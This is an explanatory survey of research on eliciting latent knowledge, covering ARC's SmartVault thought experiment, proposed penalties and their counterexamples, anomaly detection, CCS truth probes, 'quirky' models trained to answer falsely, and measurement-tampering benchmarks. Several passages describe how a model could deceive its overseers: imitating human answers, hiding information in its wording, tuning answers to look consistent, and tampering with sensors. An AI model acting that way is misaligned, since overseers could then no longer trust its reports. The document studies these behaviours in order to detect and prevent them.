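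Christiano's first attempt to deal with this, earlier in 2021, already had two heads on a shared model of the world, but both answered questions. One was meant to answer honestly and the other to predict human answers. He illustrated the problem by counting the bits needed to specify each part. Suppose the world model takes a trillion bits. An honest head might take 10,000 more, because it has to contain rules for putting the model's concepts into words. A head that predicts human answers might take only 1,000 more, because the world model already contains people who know how to use words. A preference for simplicity would then favour the head that predicts human answers by 9,000 bits.

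His remedy was to make the honest head pay for itself, in two stages:

1. Choose both heads and half of the world model, leaving out everything about how people answer questions. This costs N/2 + 11,000 bits.
2. Fill in the rest of the world model, accepting only versions in which the two heads agree on a set of carefully checked questions.

Very few ways of filling in the rest would make the simulated people use language correctly. If only one in 2^10,000 does, then knowing that the heads agree shortens the second stage by 10,000 bits, to N/2 − 10,000. The total is N + 1,000 bits, the same as for the human simulator. In effect, the rules for using language help to specify the people, so the total does not count those rules twice.

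At best this removes the honest head's disadvantage without giving it an advantage. Christiano hoped to create an advantage with a second, more careful labelling process that would catch some of the ordinary labellers' mistakes. Imitating ordinary labellers would then no longer fit the data, and imitating the careful process would take more bits to specify. Evan Hubinger, who worked on the proposal with him, identified many problems with it and patched some of them in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*.

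Christiano himself soon found a case that the remedy did not seem to cover. In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, the human simulator contains its own copy of the human world model (P and O in the formulas above) and borrows nothing from the predictor's model of people. A direct translator needs the map c instead, which may be more complicated. People arrived at their world model partly by looking for simple explanations, so it may be simple to specify, but nothing guarantees that the map from an alien world model is also simple. Christiano called the argument shaky, but he thought it pointed to a real problem.

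In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, Christiano also considered keeping the model ignorant of people, so that it would have no model of them to reuse. But a realistic environment is full of things people have made, which reveal how people think. The question-and-answer training also provides enough information to infer the human world model from scratch. He was also uneasy about a safety method that depends on hiding a fixed set of facts from an increasingly capable system.

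This is why the 2021 report focuses on a reporter that models people by itself. Preventing weight-sharing would not stop such a reporter, but a method that did would probably also work against one that borrows the predictor's model. Christiano and colleagues also considered whether the presence of people inside the predictor might help an honest reporter, but were quite sceptical.

### What the planner knows

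A direct translator can report only what the predictor has computed, and predicting footage doesn't require computing everything about the vault. A plan might permanently replace the camera's signal with the footage that would have appeared if the vault had done nothing. Once the predictor has computed that this will happen, the real diamond no longer affects its forecasts, so it could stop tracking that diamond and use the same variable for the one in the false footage. Even a perfect translation of that variable would then answer "yes" to "Is the diamond in the vault?", whatever had happened to the real diamond. As with the photograph in front of the lens, the owner could discover the problem by asking about the camera instead.

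That question may fail if the plan builds a second AI that is too clever for the predictor to anticipate. The predictor might establish only that the footage will look normal whatever the second AI does, without ever working out whether it will tamper with the camera. The owner would then have to ask whether the plan creates an AI that *could* tamper with the camera. In both cases, the right question would expose the danger, but someone has to think of asking it. Neither case violates ARC's condition on answers, because the predictor does not know where the real diamond is.

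The gap is more serious if another part of the system has the missing knowledge. In the basic SmartVault, the planner can be a brute-force search that tries action sequences and has no knowledge of its own. A more capable system would have a learned planner, which might choose an action because of an effect that the predictor never computes. Similarly, someone who plagiarizes a text knows where it came from, but a reader may be unable to tell from the text alone. Christiano and colleagues mention learned planners in a footnote, where they say that developers would also need to elicit the knowledge of each such model, but they do not expect this to change the basic picture.

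One way to close the gap is to put three small heads on one large shared body. The predictor head learns from recorded footage, the planner head learns from human feedback on the actions it proposes, and the reporter head learns to answer questions. The body reads the observations and any actions the planner has chosen so far, and the planner proposes the next one. People question the reporter about the likely consequences before they give their feedback, so honest answers would improve the planner's training. Because the body does most of the computation, the reporter should have access to most of what the planner relies on. Developers could also feed the planner head's activations, weights and outputs into the reporter.

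This arrangement gives the reporter access to the planner's knowledge, but it does not make the reporter a direct translator. It also requires developers to build the planner and reporter together, or at least to see inside the planner. If they can attach a reporter only to the predictor, the reporter may answer every question honestly and still fail to explain why the planner chose the plan.

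## Penalties meant to favour honest answers, and the cases that defeat them (2021–2022)

Correct labels cannot separate a direct translator from a human simulator, so training needs something else that can. Christiano and colleagues looked for it without training any networks. They examined each idea through a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who tries to describe a possible world in which the method fails.

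### How the game works

A round has five steps:

1. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter.
2. The breaker describes a world in which it might fail, including how the predictor reasons and how people answer questions.
3. The builder says which reporter training ought to produce in that world.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead.
5. The builder may object that the story is implausible or contradicts itself, and may demand more detail.

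If the objection succeeds, the breaker has to find another world; otherwise, the builder has to find another method. A single unambiguous failure is enough to defeat a method, even if it occurs in an unlikely world.

Christiano and colleagues hold methods to this standard because one that works on systems of roughly human ability might stop working soon afterwards, when there may be little time to invent another. The game also lets them reject many methods on paper in the time it would take to build and test one. ARC acknowledges on its website that this approach can miss methods that exploit some structure real networks happen to have. A counterexample shows only that a method does not rule out a bad reporter, and experiments are needed to find out how often training would produce one.

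The early rounds concern the labels. Suppose a person could think of a hundred flaws in the camera's software. The vault's operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits 9, while an observer checks 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. If the operator supplies the labels, a reporter that imitates the observer will get this case wrong. But a reporter could instead imitate a more thorough person who checks all hundred flaws, and it would still miss a flaw that depends on physics nobody knows.

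The builder can then use AI assistants to teach people more physics. The breaker replies that gradient descent might learn to predict the footage with far fewer resources than any assistant would need to learn to explain it, so with equal resources people would still understand less than the model. Finally, the builder has people adopt whatever model of the world predicts the footage best, a proposal known as imitative generalization. But that model might have no variable for diamonds or robbers, in which case people could not use it to tell whether the diamond is safe.

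After these rounds, Christiano and colleagues turned to penalties on the reporter itself. Training would minimize

L_answer + λR,

where R measures some property of the reporter and λ sets how much it counts. With error-free labels, the totals for the two reporters differ only in R, so the builder has to find an R that is always smaller for the direct translator.

### Complexity and computation time

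A penalty on complexity, such as the sum of the squared weights, might favour a direct translator over a human simulator. The simulator has to contain a whole human model of the world, with all its concepts, the relations between them and a procedure for reasoning about them, while the translator needs only a rule for finding each concept among the predictor's variables. The advantage looks larger if developers train a reporter for a single question, because the translator then needs only a few rules.

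The breaker responds by making the predictor bigger. The human model stays the same size, but the translation rules can keep growing. A rule for counting the people in a room may be short if the predictor represents solid bodies. It gets longer if the predictor represents molecules, and longer still if it represents atoms or fields.

Christiano and colleagues work this out for the Game of Life, where people see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block. People also have a short table of objects that gives each object's number of live cells, how it moves and how often it emerges from a patch of random activity. The object they call D, for example, has five live cells and travels diagonally. A human simulator needs this table and a procedure for finding histories that fit the counts, while a direct translator needs the exact pattern of cells for each object in the table.

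For small objects, translation is cheap. D is a pattern that players of the game call a glider, and it fits in a square of three by three cells, so nine bits are enough to specify it. Now suppose that people also recognize a moving object that fills a square of 1,000 by 1,000 cells and has no simpler description. The translator needs a million bits for this object alone. The object's entry in the human table hardly grows, because twenty bits are enough to write any number up to a million. If the whole human simulator takes 10,000 bits, a penalty on complexity now favours it by a factor of about a hundred. (These sizes are illustrative; Christiano and colleagues argue only that the translator's cost grows in proportion to the number of cells and the simulator's grows more slowly.)

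The same example may also defeat a penalty on computation time. The translator has to compare a million cells to find the large object, while the simulator works with counts, which can become coarser as the objects get bigger. If a predictor had 10¹³ variables and most questions required reading many of them, translation could be very slow.

However, the translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed about what is happening, whereas a human simulator has to reason from the footage again for every question. This saves computation, an advantage the translator lacks under a penalty on complexity. The saving might grow as the predictor improves, because a better predictor solves harder problems.

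The breaker replies that the training questions may not require hard reasoning. Some problems, such as recovering an encrypted message from its ciphertext, are practically impossible, but the predictor probably can't solve those either, so the translator would have nothing to reuse. The builder needs questions that the predictor has answered and that a human simulator could answer only slowly. Christiano and colleagues had no method for producing such questions, but they couldn't rule one out, and they thought this counterexample left much more hope than the earlier ones.

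Most of Christiano and colleagues' other counterexamples assume that translating from the predictor is harder than simulating a person. They considered it possible that real predictors would mostly use human concepts, in which case a simple penalty might be enough. But they also pointed out that researchers could recognize only some of the computation inside large language models, and that models might become harder to understand as they surpassed people.

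### Where the reporter looks

The predictor computes the predicted footage last. A human simulator needs that footage, whereas a direct translator can use the variables that led to it. The builder therefore lets the reporter read any activations but penalizes it for all the computation needed to produce the ones it reads. The penalty also has to cover the reporter's own computation. Otherwise, the lowest penalty would go to a reporter that read only the inputs and repeated the predictor's work.

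Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and much later the screen rips. The direct translator can answer "gone" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the human simulator cannot answer until the predictor has computed whether the footage will contain a clue such as the rip.

The predictor can also compute what people will believe before it computes what is true. In the breaker's example, a careful robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the predictor has computed the tampering, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, although the theft is still undecided. A reporter could stop as soon as it had established either that the diamond would be safe or that people would think so. It would finish earlier on average than an honest reporter,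 and in this case it would answer "safe" whatever the robber did next.

Christiano and colleagues also suggest penalizing a reporter by the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with. A direct translator is specific to its predictor. It might determine whether the diamond is in the room by checking whether variables 38 and 187 are equal, and those variables would mean something else in a different predictor. The human simulator uses only the footage, so it works with any predictor that represents footage in the same way and would be penalized more.

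They justify this by counting the description of the predictor and the reporter together. Someone who has the human model and a dictionary for translating into it knows a good deal about the predictor, so the dictionary's bits also help describe the predictor. During training, their algorithm searches for a simpler predictor whose forecasts still fit the reporter's answers. The penalty falls if the search cannot simplify the predictor much.

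But a reporter could store a description of the predictor it expects and compare it with the actual one, using a few random checks per question. If they matched, the reporter would behave as a human simulator, and otherwise it would produce nonsense, so it would work with exactly one predictor. The description would take little space if the predictor were large but simple, as with the Game of Life, where the same three rules govern every cell however big the grid is. A real predictor also has to specify the world's initial contents, including people and their psychology, which is far from simple. Christiano and colleagues doubted that this complexity would rescue the method, but they didn't consider the question completely settled.

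### Comparing answers across inputs

A human simulator makes each answer convincing on its own, so its answers to different inputs may be inconsistent. Given two nearly identical plans, one with visible tampering and one with hidden tampering, it would report tampering only in the first. People could notice this inconsistency and penalize it.

Christiano and colleagues give a subtler example. A robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops the theft. Across all plans, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that nothing seems to have happened. Some plans have a harmless-looking property X, such as repeated memory reads, which can freeze the camera's picture. The predictor has learned that X raises the chance of tampering to 49%. People can recognize X but think it makes no difference.

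For plans with X, the predictor forecasts footage of a safe diamond about half the time. The direct translator reports a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance of successful defence, with the two events independent. Given footage of a safe diamond, the human simulator can explain it by the vault stopping the robber or by something tampering with the camera. Both seemed equally unlikely beforehand, so each gets about half the probability, and there is little reason to think both happened.

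| Among plans with X | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 49% | 24.9% |
| Diamond safe | 1% | 24.9% |
| Both | 0.49% | 0.25% |
| Both, if they were independent | 0.49% | 6.2% |

(Christiano and colleagues give 0.5% as the human simulator's figure for both. That is its share of the forecasts in which the diamond looks safe; among all plans with X it is half as large.)

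The human simulator's two explanations almost never occur together, although independent events with these frequencies would coincide in 6% of cases. Nothing in the vault prevents both from happening. The pattern arises because the simulator explains the footage with a model that leaves out what X does. People can detect it without learning what X does, because they only need to notice that the diamond looks safe more often with X than they expected. Penalising negative correlations in such cases would favour the direct translator. If the diamond looked safe less often than people expected, the correlation would be positive, and the penalty would have to apply to positive correlations instead.

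The two events might not actually be independent, since the vault might have the resources for only one. But the human simulator's correlation would still be more negative than the direct translator's. The number of possible comparisons between inputs is also enormous, so answering honestly might be the easiest way to pass them all. Christiano and colleagues compare this with a result in complexity theory: a weak verifier can check far more claims by questioning two provers who can't communicate than by questioning one.

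A reporter could nevertheless start from the human simulator's answers, work out which correlations would look suspicious, and adjust the answers to push those correlations the other way. Its answers would look *more* consistent than honest ones. To do this, it has to know where people's expectations are wrong, which seems to require running the predictor many times. But the breaker supposes that a model of intermediate size could reveal the same errors. If the human model has size N and the predictor 10¹²N, running a model of size 2N would take almost no compute by comparison. Christiano and colleagues call their argument "very far from watertight" and think some other check might still give honest answers a large advantage.

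They were fairly optimistic at this point. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a solution for the worst case was possible, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. Several penalties had at least made the bad reporter's task harder, and no single counterexample seemed to reveal a fundamental obstacle.

### The 2022 prize

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to take the builder's role. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. A proposal earned a prize if it overcame every counterexample ARC had already listed, but none survived the new counterexamples. Most submissions explored approaches ARC had already considered.

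When two situations produce identical footage, only the direct translator's answers can differ. Several entrants therefore proposed rewarding answers that vary with the predictor's state. But a reporter could use the predictor's activations as random numbers to pick a story that fits the footage, so its answers would vary without reflecting what happened in the vault.

Many prize-winning entries tried to reward variation in the reporter's answers only when it was useful. They give the answers to a second AI, which uses them for a task such as guessing the predictor's activations. Honest answers should help more than random stories, which are hard to use. But a reporter can hide information in its wording. If twenty sentences each have two equivalent phrasings, the choice of phrasing conveys twenty bits whatever the sentences mean. Entrants responded by restricting the form of the answers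 and requiring them to be consistent. In ARC's harder counterexample, the reporter encodes information in its choice of facts. It could invent events on the far side of the moon, where nothing in the footage would contradict it. Excluding irrelevant questions would fix that case, but the footage may also leave relevant questions open, such as whether someone tampered with the camera.

Other entrants tried to limit what the reporter could read, hoping it would have enough information to translate but not to reconstruct the footage. If the reporter chooses which activations to read, the earlier counterexample applies again, because a few activations may determine what people will believe before anything determines what is true. Developers could instead assign it a fixed set for each question. But a predictor might store its conclusions as a list of sentences in some internal language, in the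 order it reached them, so no fixed set would reliably contain the answer. Random sets fail if a human simulator needs far fewer activations than a translator, since almost any set sufficient for translation would also suffice for simulation.

A compressor could reduce the predictor's state to a short code that is sufficient for answering many questions but not for reconstructing the footage. ARC replied that the compressor could run the human simulator itself and encode only the resulting answers. That code would be shorter than one suitable for translation, because it would omit everything that means nothing to people. The obvious way to compute it, listing every possible world, is infeasible. ARC expected a practical compressor to use something like translation in some places and imitation in others.

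Sam Marks, one of the winners, proposed penalizing sudden changes in the answers. For example, in a series of thefts, a robber might raise a fake screen in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until the screen goes up between two frames. Each theft differs only slightly from the last, but the human simulator answers "gone" while the screen's movement is visible and switches to "safe" once it isn't. The penalty would need a measure of how much the world has changed, and the obvious one is the change in the predictor's activations. This measure fails if the predictor stores sentences, because inserting the word "not" barely changes a sentence but greatly changes what it describes. The direct translator's answers would then jump more than the human simulator's.

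Abram Demski's entry uses the reporter to run experiments on the predictor. A person asks what would follow if some answer had been different, and the system makes the smallest change to the predictor's state that produces the new answer. It then recomputes everything that depends on the change and checks whether the reporter's other answers still make sense. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that monitors one small group of activations. If they look normal, it simulates a person. If they have been altered, it reads the alteration as a coded instruction, such as "suppose the door was open", and simulates a person imagining that. Altering these activations takes a smaller change than altering the predictor's picture of the vault, so the system will alter them instead, and all the answers will seem plausible.

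The remaining family of prize-winning proposals trains a sequence of predictors, each slightly more capable than the last, with a reporter for each, and penalises only the difference between neighbouring reporters. For a very simple predictor, translation may be the easiest way to answer, and small updates might then preserve it. ARC notes that many machine-learning researchers similarly hope that a system trained to be honest early on will remain so because each update is small. In ARC's counterexample, a predictor acquires a second way of predicting. In the Game of Life, it might track cells at first and later begin to track gliders as whole objects, with the second method contributing only a little to each forecast. The reporter still needs a complete new set of translation rules to use that small contribution. If those rules are penalised more heavily than a human simulator, training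 may add the simulator, and the resulting reporter will translate some of the predictor's knowledge and imitate people about the rest.

### Training many reporters

For developers who already have a powerful model, a situation the worst-case game does not address, Christiano and colleagues recommend training many different reporters and treating a plan as dangerous if any of them reports tampering. They expect that when a reporter fails on unfamiliar plans, it will mostly do so by answering as a person would. A report of tampering therefore deserves attention when a person would see nothing wrong, even if all the other reporters disagree.

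Some prize entrants proposed the opposite, which was to select reporters that agree with one another. If training usually produces human simulators, selecting for agreement will favour them. The rule that Christiano and colleagues recommend needs only one honest reporter.

They would vary the reporters' architectures, training algorithms and penalties, and combine penalties for complexity, computation time and working with many predictors. Different people would supply the labels. One small set would be checked very carefully, and another would be made as hard as possible for a human simulator. Some reporters would learn from data that the predictor had never processed, so that the predictor had less information about what the human evaluators could do. A penalty that failed would do little harm, because the other reporters would still be there.

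The alarms are useful only if developers have not trained any reporter to sound alarming or to differ from the others for the sake of variety. Adding reporters also increases false alarms. If twenty reporters each wrongly flagged 1% of safe plans, and their mistakes were independent, together they would flag 18%. Christiano and colleagues thought the approach might work in practice when the main difficulty was translation, but they expected it would almost certainly break down for large models that do their own learning or optimization internally.

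### From answers to anomalies

The 2021 report also mentions a less developed idea, which its writers found the most promising. People expect a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to be there after eleven. A direct translator's answers follow this pattern because something in the predictor keeps the diamond in place, whereas a human simulator's answers follow it because it looks for stories that people find normal. The reason for the consistency might therefore distinguish the two reporters, even if their answers are equally consistent.

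By November 2022, ARC was working almost entirely on this idea. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* drops the reporter and applies the idea directly to the forecasts. Developers collect cases in which the diamond appears safe because it is safe. They then look for a mechanistic explanation of that pattern, an account of how the model's weights produce it on those inputs. When a new forecast shows a diamond, they test whether the same explanation covers it. Normally the images match from frame to frame because light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a copy between frames, the images match because the copy is good, so the usual explanation no longer applies.

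An anomaly detector has a narrower task than the model in the 2021 specification, which must be able to answer any plain question in words. The detector checks only whether one chosen pattern has its usual cause, and it need not identify the unusual one. This removes the need to find the human concept of a diamond among the activations or to train a reporter on human answers. The forecasts can stay unchanged. The detector succeeds if it flags every tampered forecast without flagging too many good ones.

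Developers cannot be sure that their examples contain no tampering, so ARC proposes a rule that allows for a little. They choose a number ε larger than the share of cases that could have a bad cause. Any set of causes that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the pattern might be the complete set of good ones. If even one such set fails to explain a new forecast, the detector flags it. Take ε to be 0.1% and consider two training sets:

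| Why the diamond appears safe | With robberies | Almost without robberies |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% | 99.9% |
| The vault stops the robber | 9.95% | 0.05% |
| Someone tampers with the camera | 0.05% | 0.05% |

To account for 99.95% of cases in the first training set, a set of causes must include the vault's defence but can omit tampering, so the detector accepts the defence and flags tampering. In the second training set, a set of causes can omit either one, so a plan that really protects the diamond looks as suspicious as one that fakes the footage. ARC considered this a serious problem because people want a capable system precisely for plans they have not seen before.

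One possible remedy is a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If nobody tries to steal the diamond, or the vault stops the robber, both sensors give normal readings because the diamond is in place. If the robber tampers with both, their readings agree for a reason unrelated to the diamond. A detector could look for the latest common cause of the two readings and accept a new plan if the plan acts through that cause. ARC postponed work on this until it had a better account of explanations.

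ARC also encouraged experiments because it thought models in 2022 already posed hard anomaly detection problems but no hard cases of eliciting latent knowledge. Researchers later measured how well anomaly detectors worked on test models. ARC still lacked an adequate definition of "explanation" and a general way to find explanations.

These two problems have since come to dominate the programme. In *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, Hilton (2025) directed readers to three critical posts by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, including one on mechanistic anomaly detection. In *Competing with sampling*, Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025) then reported that ARC had reorganized its work around the more concrete goal of understanding a network's outputs better than one could by running it on random inputs.

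Michael Winer, an ARC researcher giving his own views, lists anomaly detection as optional in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026). He writes that it is mostly on hold and that nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, though many of his colleagues still think it possible. ARC now has an algorithm that estimates the average output of one simple kind of network from its weights, more efficiently than sampling when the weights are random. This is progress on explaining networks, but the algorithm does not determine whether a particular forecast has an unusual cause.

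In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) announces his return as executive director and gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. ARC plans to find mechanistic explanations of how networks behave in training, use them to predict behaviour in new situations, and build better losses from those predictions. Christiano still believes explanations will help define losses in terms of the causes of a pattern, as the 2022 proposal intended. ARC has spent little time on that recently because he expects the main bottleneck to be finding explanations at all.

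## Probes on unchanged models, and the first models built to test them (2022–2024)

ARC judged its proposals against hypothetical predictors. By late 2022, researchers could work with language models, which were real networks that computed more than they output. The simplest reporter to attach to one was a probe, which leaves the model unchanged in the strictest sense because it doesn't alter the network's weights.

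A probe answers only the question it was trained on. (Decoders that answer in words came later.) *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also points out that people can supply training examples only for concepts they have already defined precisely. But if a probe can answer "Is this statement true?" for any text that a language model reads, people can ask about anything by writing out a possible answer and checking it with the probe. This doesn't help with a model like the SmartVault's predictor, which takes footage and actions instead of text. The activations also come from a run in which the model reads the statement, not from the run that produced a suspicious output.

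### Contrast-consistent search

Burns and colleagues wanted a truth probe that needs no labels, because human labels contain mistakes. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) turns each yes-no question into two texts, called a contrast pair. For "Are cats mammals?", x⁺ is the question followed by "Yes" and x⁻ is the question followed by "No". The model processes both texts, and CCS takes the activations at the last word fragment of each, φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻).

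These activations differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one is true and the other false. To remove the effect of the endings, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each φ(x⁺), and that of all the "No" texts from each φ(x⁻). The difference between true and false remains, because the true text ends in "Yes" for some questions and "No" for others.

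The probe computes a weighted sum of the normalized activations and squeezes it into a probability, p(x), that text x is true. Training minimizes the average over all questions of

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + [min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}]².

The consistency term, on the left, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could make it zero by always answering 0.5, so the confidence term penalizes a pair in which neither probability is near zero. The confidence term alone would allow both probabilities to be zero.

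| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To answer a question, CCS averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which gives 0.85 in the third row. The last two rows show that a probe that gets every answer backwards has the same loss as a perfect one. Burns and colleagues scored each probe's answers both as given and reversed, then kept the higher accuracy, so their evaluation used some information from the labels. They also describe a way to decide whether to reverse the answers without using labels.

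"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, which included film reviews, news topics and story endings. The averages exclude one model that had already been trained on nine of the datasets. CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted so that each option came up equally often, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. CCS was almost 13 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers on T5, but two points less accurate on RoBERTa. A probe trained only on product reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, so the direction it found was not specific to one task.

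Burns and colleagues also tried to make models answer wrongly by putting incorrectly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's outputs fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8% when it was applied to the encoder, which processes the input, but fell from 81.0% to 73.5% when it was applied to the decoder, which produces the output. Correctly answered questions at the start of the prompt had a similar effect. The encoder result therefore suggests that knowledge can survive a false output, but the unusual format may have disrupted the model's answers without making it imitate errors.

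### Other features that satisfy the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach zero CCS loss without detecting truth. For any yes-no property of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters, a probe can output 1 for x⁺ and 0 for x⁻ when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two outputs always add up to one and one of them is always zero, so the loss is zero. With 1,000 questions, there are 2^1000 ways to assign yes or no to them, and each has a probe with zero loss.

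A second theorem covers imperfect probes. A probe can be made to match the answers of an arbitrary classifier by replacing both of its probabilities with one minus their value wherever the two disagree. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and the consistency term is still 0.01. The original confidence term would fall from 0.04 to 0.01, so Farquhar and colleagues prove the theorem for a symmetrical version of the loss, which stays the same.

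These theorems do not show that training will find such a probe, or that a probe limited to weighted sums could represent it, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments, mostly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS and two other methods that don't use labels then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. The other two methods sorted the prompts by the added word instead, and so did many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights.

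Next they inserted a sentence saying whether Alice, a fictional expert, thought the review was positive. All three methods gave Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a subtler version, the prompt said that Alice always answers wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but it did not include her answer to the question. Nearly half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers about companies while remaining accurate on other topics. The other two methods mostly stayed accurate.

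Alice resembles the observer in ARC's human simulator: her opinions are as consistent as the truth, so a consistency check can't distinguish the two. Farquhar and colleagues caution that in the film reviews, the probe may represent only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one at the end of the prompt, rather than the opinion itself. Either way, the probe has found something other than the answer. A probe trained with labels worked well throughout, so the activations still contained information about the answer.

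Burns suggested in 2022 that only a few features of a model would behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the one that represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because representing what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and each set of beliefs is a candidate. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes repairing CCS by sorting the contrast pairs into clusters and normalizing each cluster separately, which should remove distractions such as "Banana". This could help with a distraction that divides the data cleanly, but the theorems still apply. CCS can find truth when truth is the most prominent remaining difference between the two texts in a pair, but nothing in the loss ensures that it is.

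### Quirky models

A wrong answer from a probe on an ordinary model is hard to interpret, because the probe may have failed or the model may lack the information. Researchers therefore began to build test models that give false answers to questions they can answer correctly.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 test models. Every prompt contains a name. Training rewards the correct answer when the name is Alice, and the answer given by a plausible but faulty rule when it is Bob. In the addition dataset, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the sum, so 34 + 21 = 65 is marked true. When the question is whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, Bob's rule checks whether it lies east of Greenwich, so the answer for Nairobi is yes.

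Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on prompts with Alice's name and then tested them on prompts with Bob's. The correct answer and the model's output coincide on Alice's prompts, so a probe could learn either one, but they can differ on Bob's. Probes on middle layers mostly kept giving the correct answer on Bob's prompts, while those on later layers sometimes gave Bob's answer instead. To choose a layer without using Bob's prompts, they took the earliest one where a probe's advantage over chance on Alice's prompts was at least 95% of the best layer's.

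They report how much of a gap each probe recovers:

(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the AUROC, measured against the correct answers, of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers from the last layer. The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict the correct answers from the last layer on Alice's prompts. A probe that recovers 0% of the gap between them does no better than one that copies Bob's answers, and a probe that recovers 100% does as well on Bob's prompts as the ceiling probe does on Alice's.

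| Result | Training prompts | Test prompts | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | Alice, any difficulty | Bob, any difficulty | AUROC of about 0.85, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.89 |
| 75% | Alice, easiest quarter | Bob, hardest quarter | AUROC of 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87 |
| 0.95 | Alice, easiest quarter | Alice and Bob, hardest quarter | Probability that a random prompt of Bob's looks more anomalous than one of Alice's |

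The 75% figure comes from the test closest to ARC's problem, in which people can label only easy cases but need answers about hard ones, where the output is unreliable. It is an average over very different datasets. The best probe recovered 92% of the gap for hemispheres and for the sentiment of reviews, but 49% for subtraction and 40% for science questions. On two datasets the models barely learned Bob's errors, so there was almost no gap to recover and the percentages there are meaningless.

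The best probe was a logistic regression trained on labelled contrast pairs. CCS recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy prompts, but only 15% when trained on all the prompts, including those nobody could label. This is a poor result, because CCS is meant to use unlabelled data. CCS was also sensitive to wording. When Mallen and colleagues worded the prompts in many different ways for one model, Mistral 7B, the share CCS recovered fell from 67% to about zero, while the best labelled probe's share fell from 87% to 83%. One advantage of CCS was that it rarely switched to Bob's answers. Few CCS probes worked well on Alice's prompts, but those that did usually worked on Bob's too.

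### The anomaly detector and the names

The 0.95 figure comes from a detector that scores prompts rather than answering questions. For each prompt, it lists the outputs of the probes at every layer. It learns how these lists normally vary on Alice's easy prompts and scores a new prompt by how far its list is from them, so it needs no examples of Bob. It checks only whether the probe outputs look unusual, whereas ARC had wanted a detector that checks whether a model's output has its usual explanation.

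Prompts that call for errors could look unusual simply because they contain a different name. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) repeated the test in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* with 16 reliable names, which call for correct answers, and 16 unreliable names, which call for errors. They trained detectors on four of the reliable names and tested them on unseen names. On Mistral 7B, the added names made the same detector perform worse or no better on every dataset except one. Two detectors that work directly on activations averaged 0.82 and 0.85 on Mistral, and 0.74 and 0.76 on the more capable Llama 3.1 8B.

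Arithmetic errors remained easy to detect, with detectors on Llama averaging 0.93 for addition. But the detectors averaged 0.49 for city populations and 0.53 for the sentiment of reviews, close to chance, although Llama had learned to make both kinds of error. The original 0.95 therefore probably overstates how well a detector would identify a false answer when the prompt contains no telltale word.

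### Measurement tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) contains the closest experimental counterpart to the SmartVault. The vault is a list in a short Python program and starts with a diamond object inside. Code for a protector and a robber then acts on the list, followed by three measurements: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber removes the diamond, but all three measurements still look right because the robber leaves a rock that is just as hard and the protector has already rigged the shine reading and the description.

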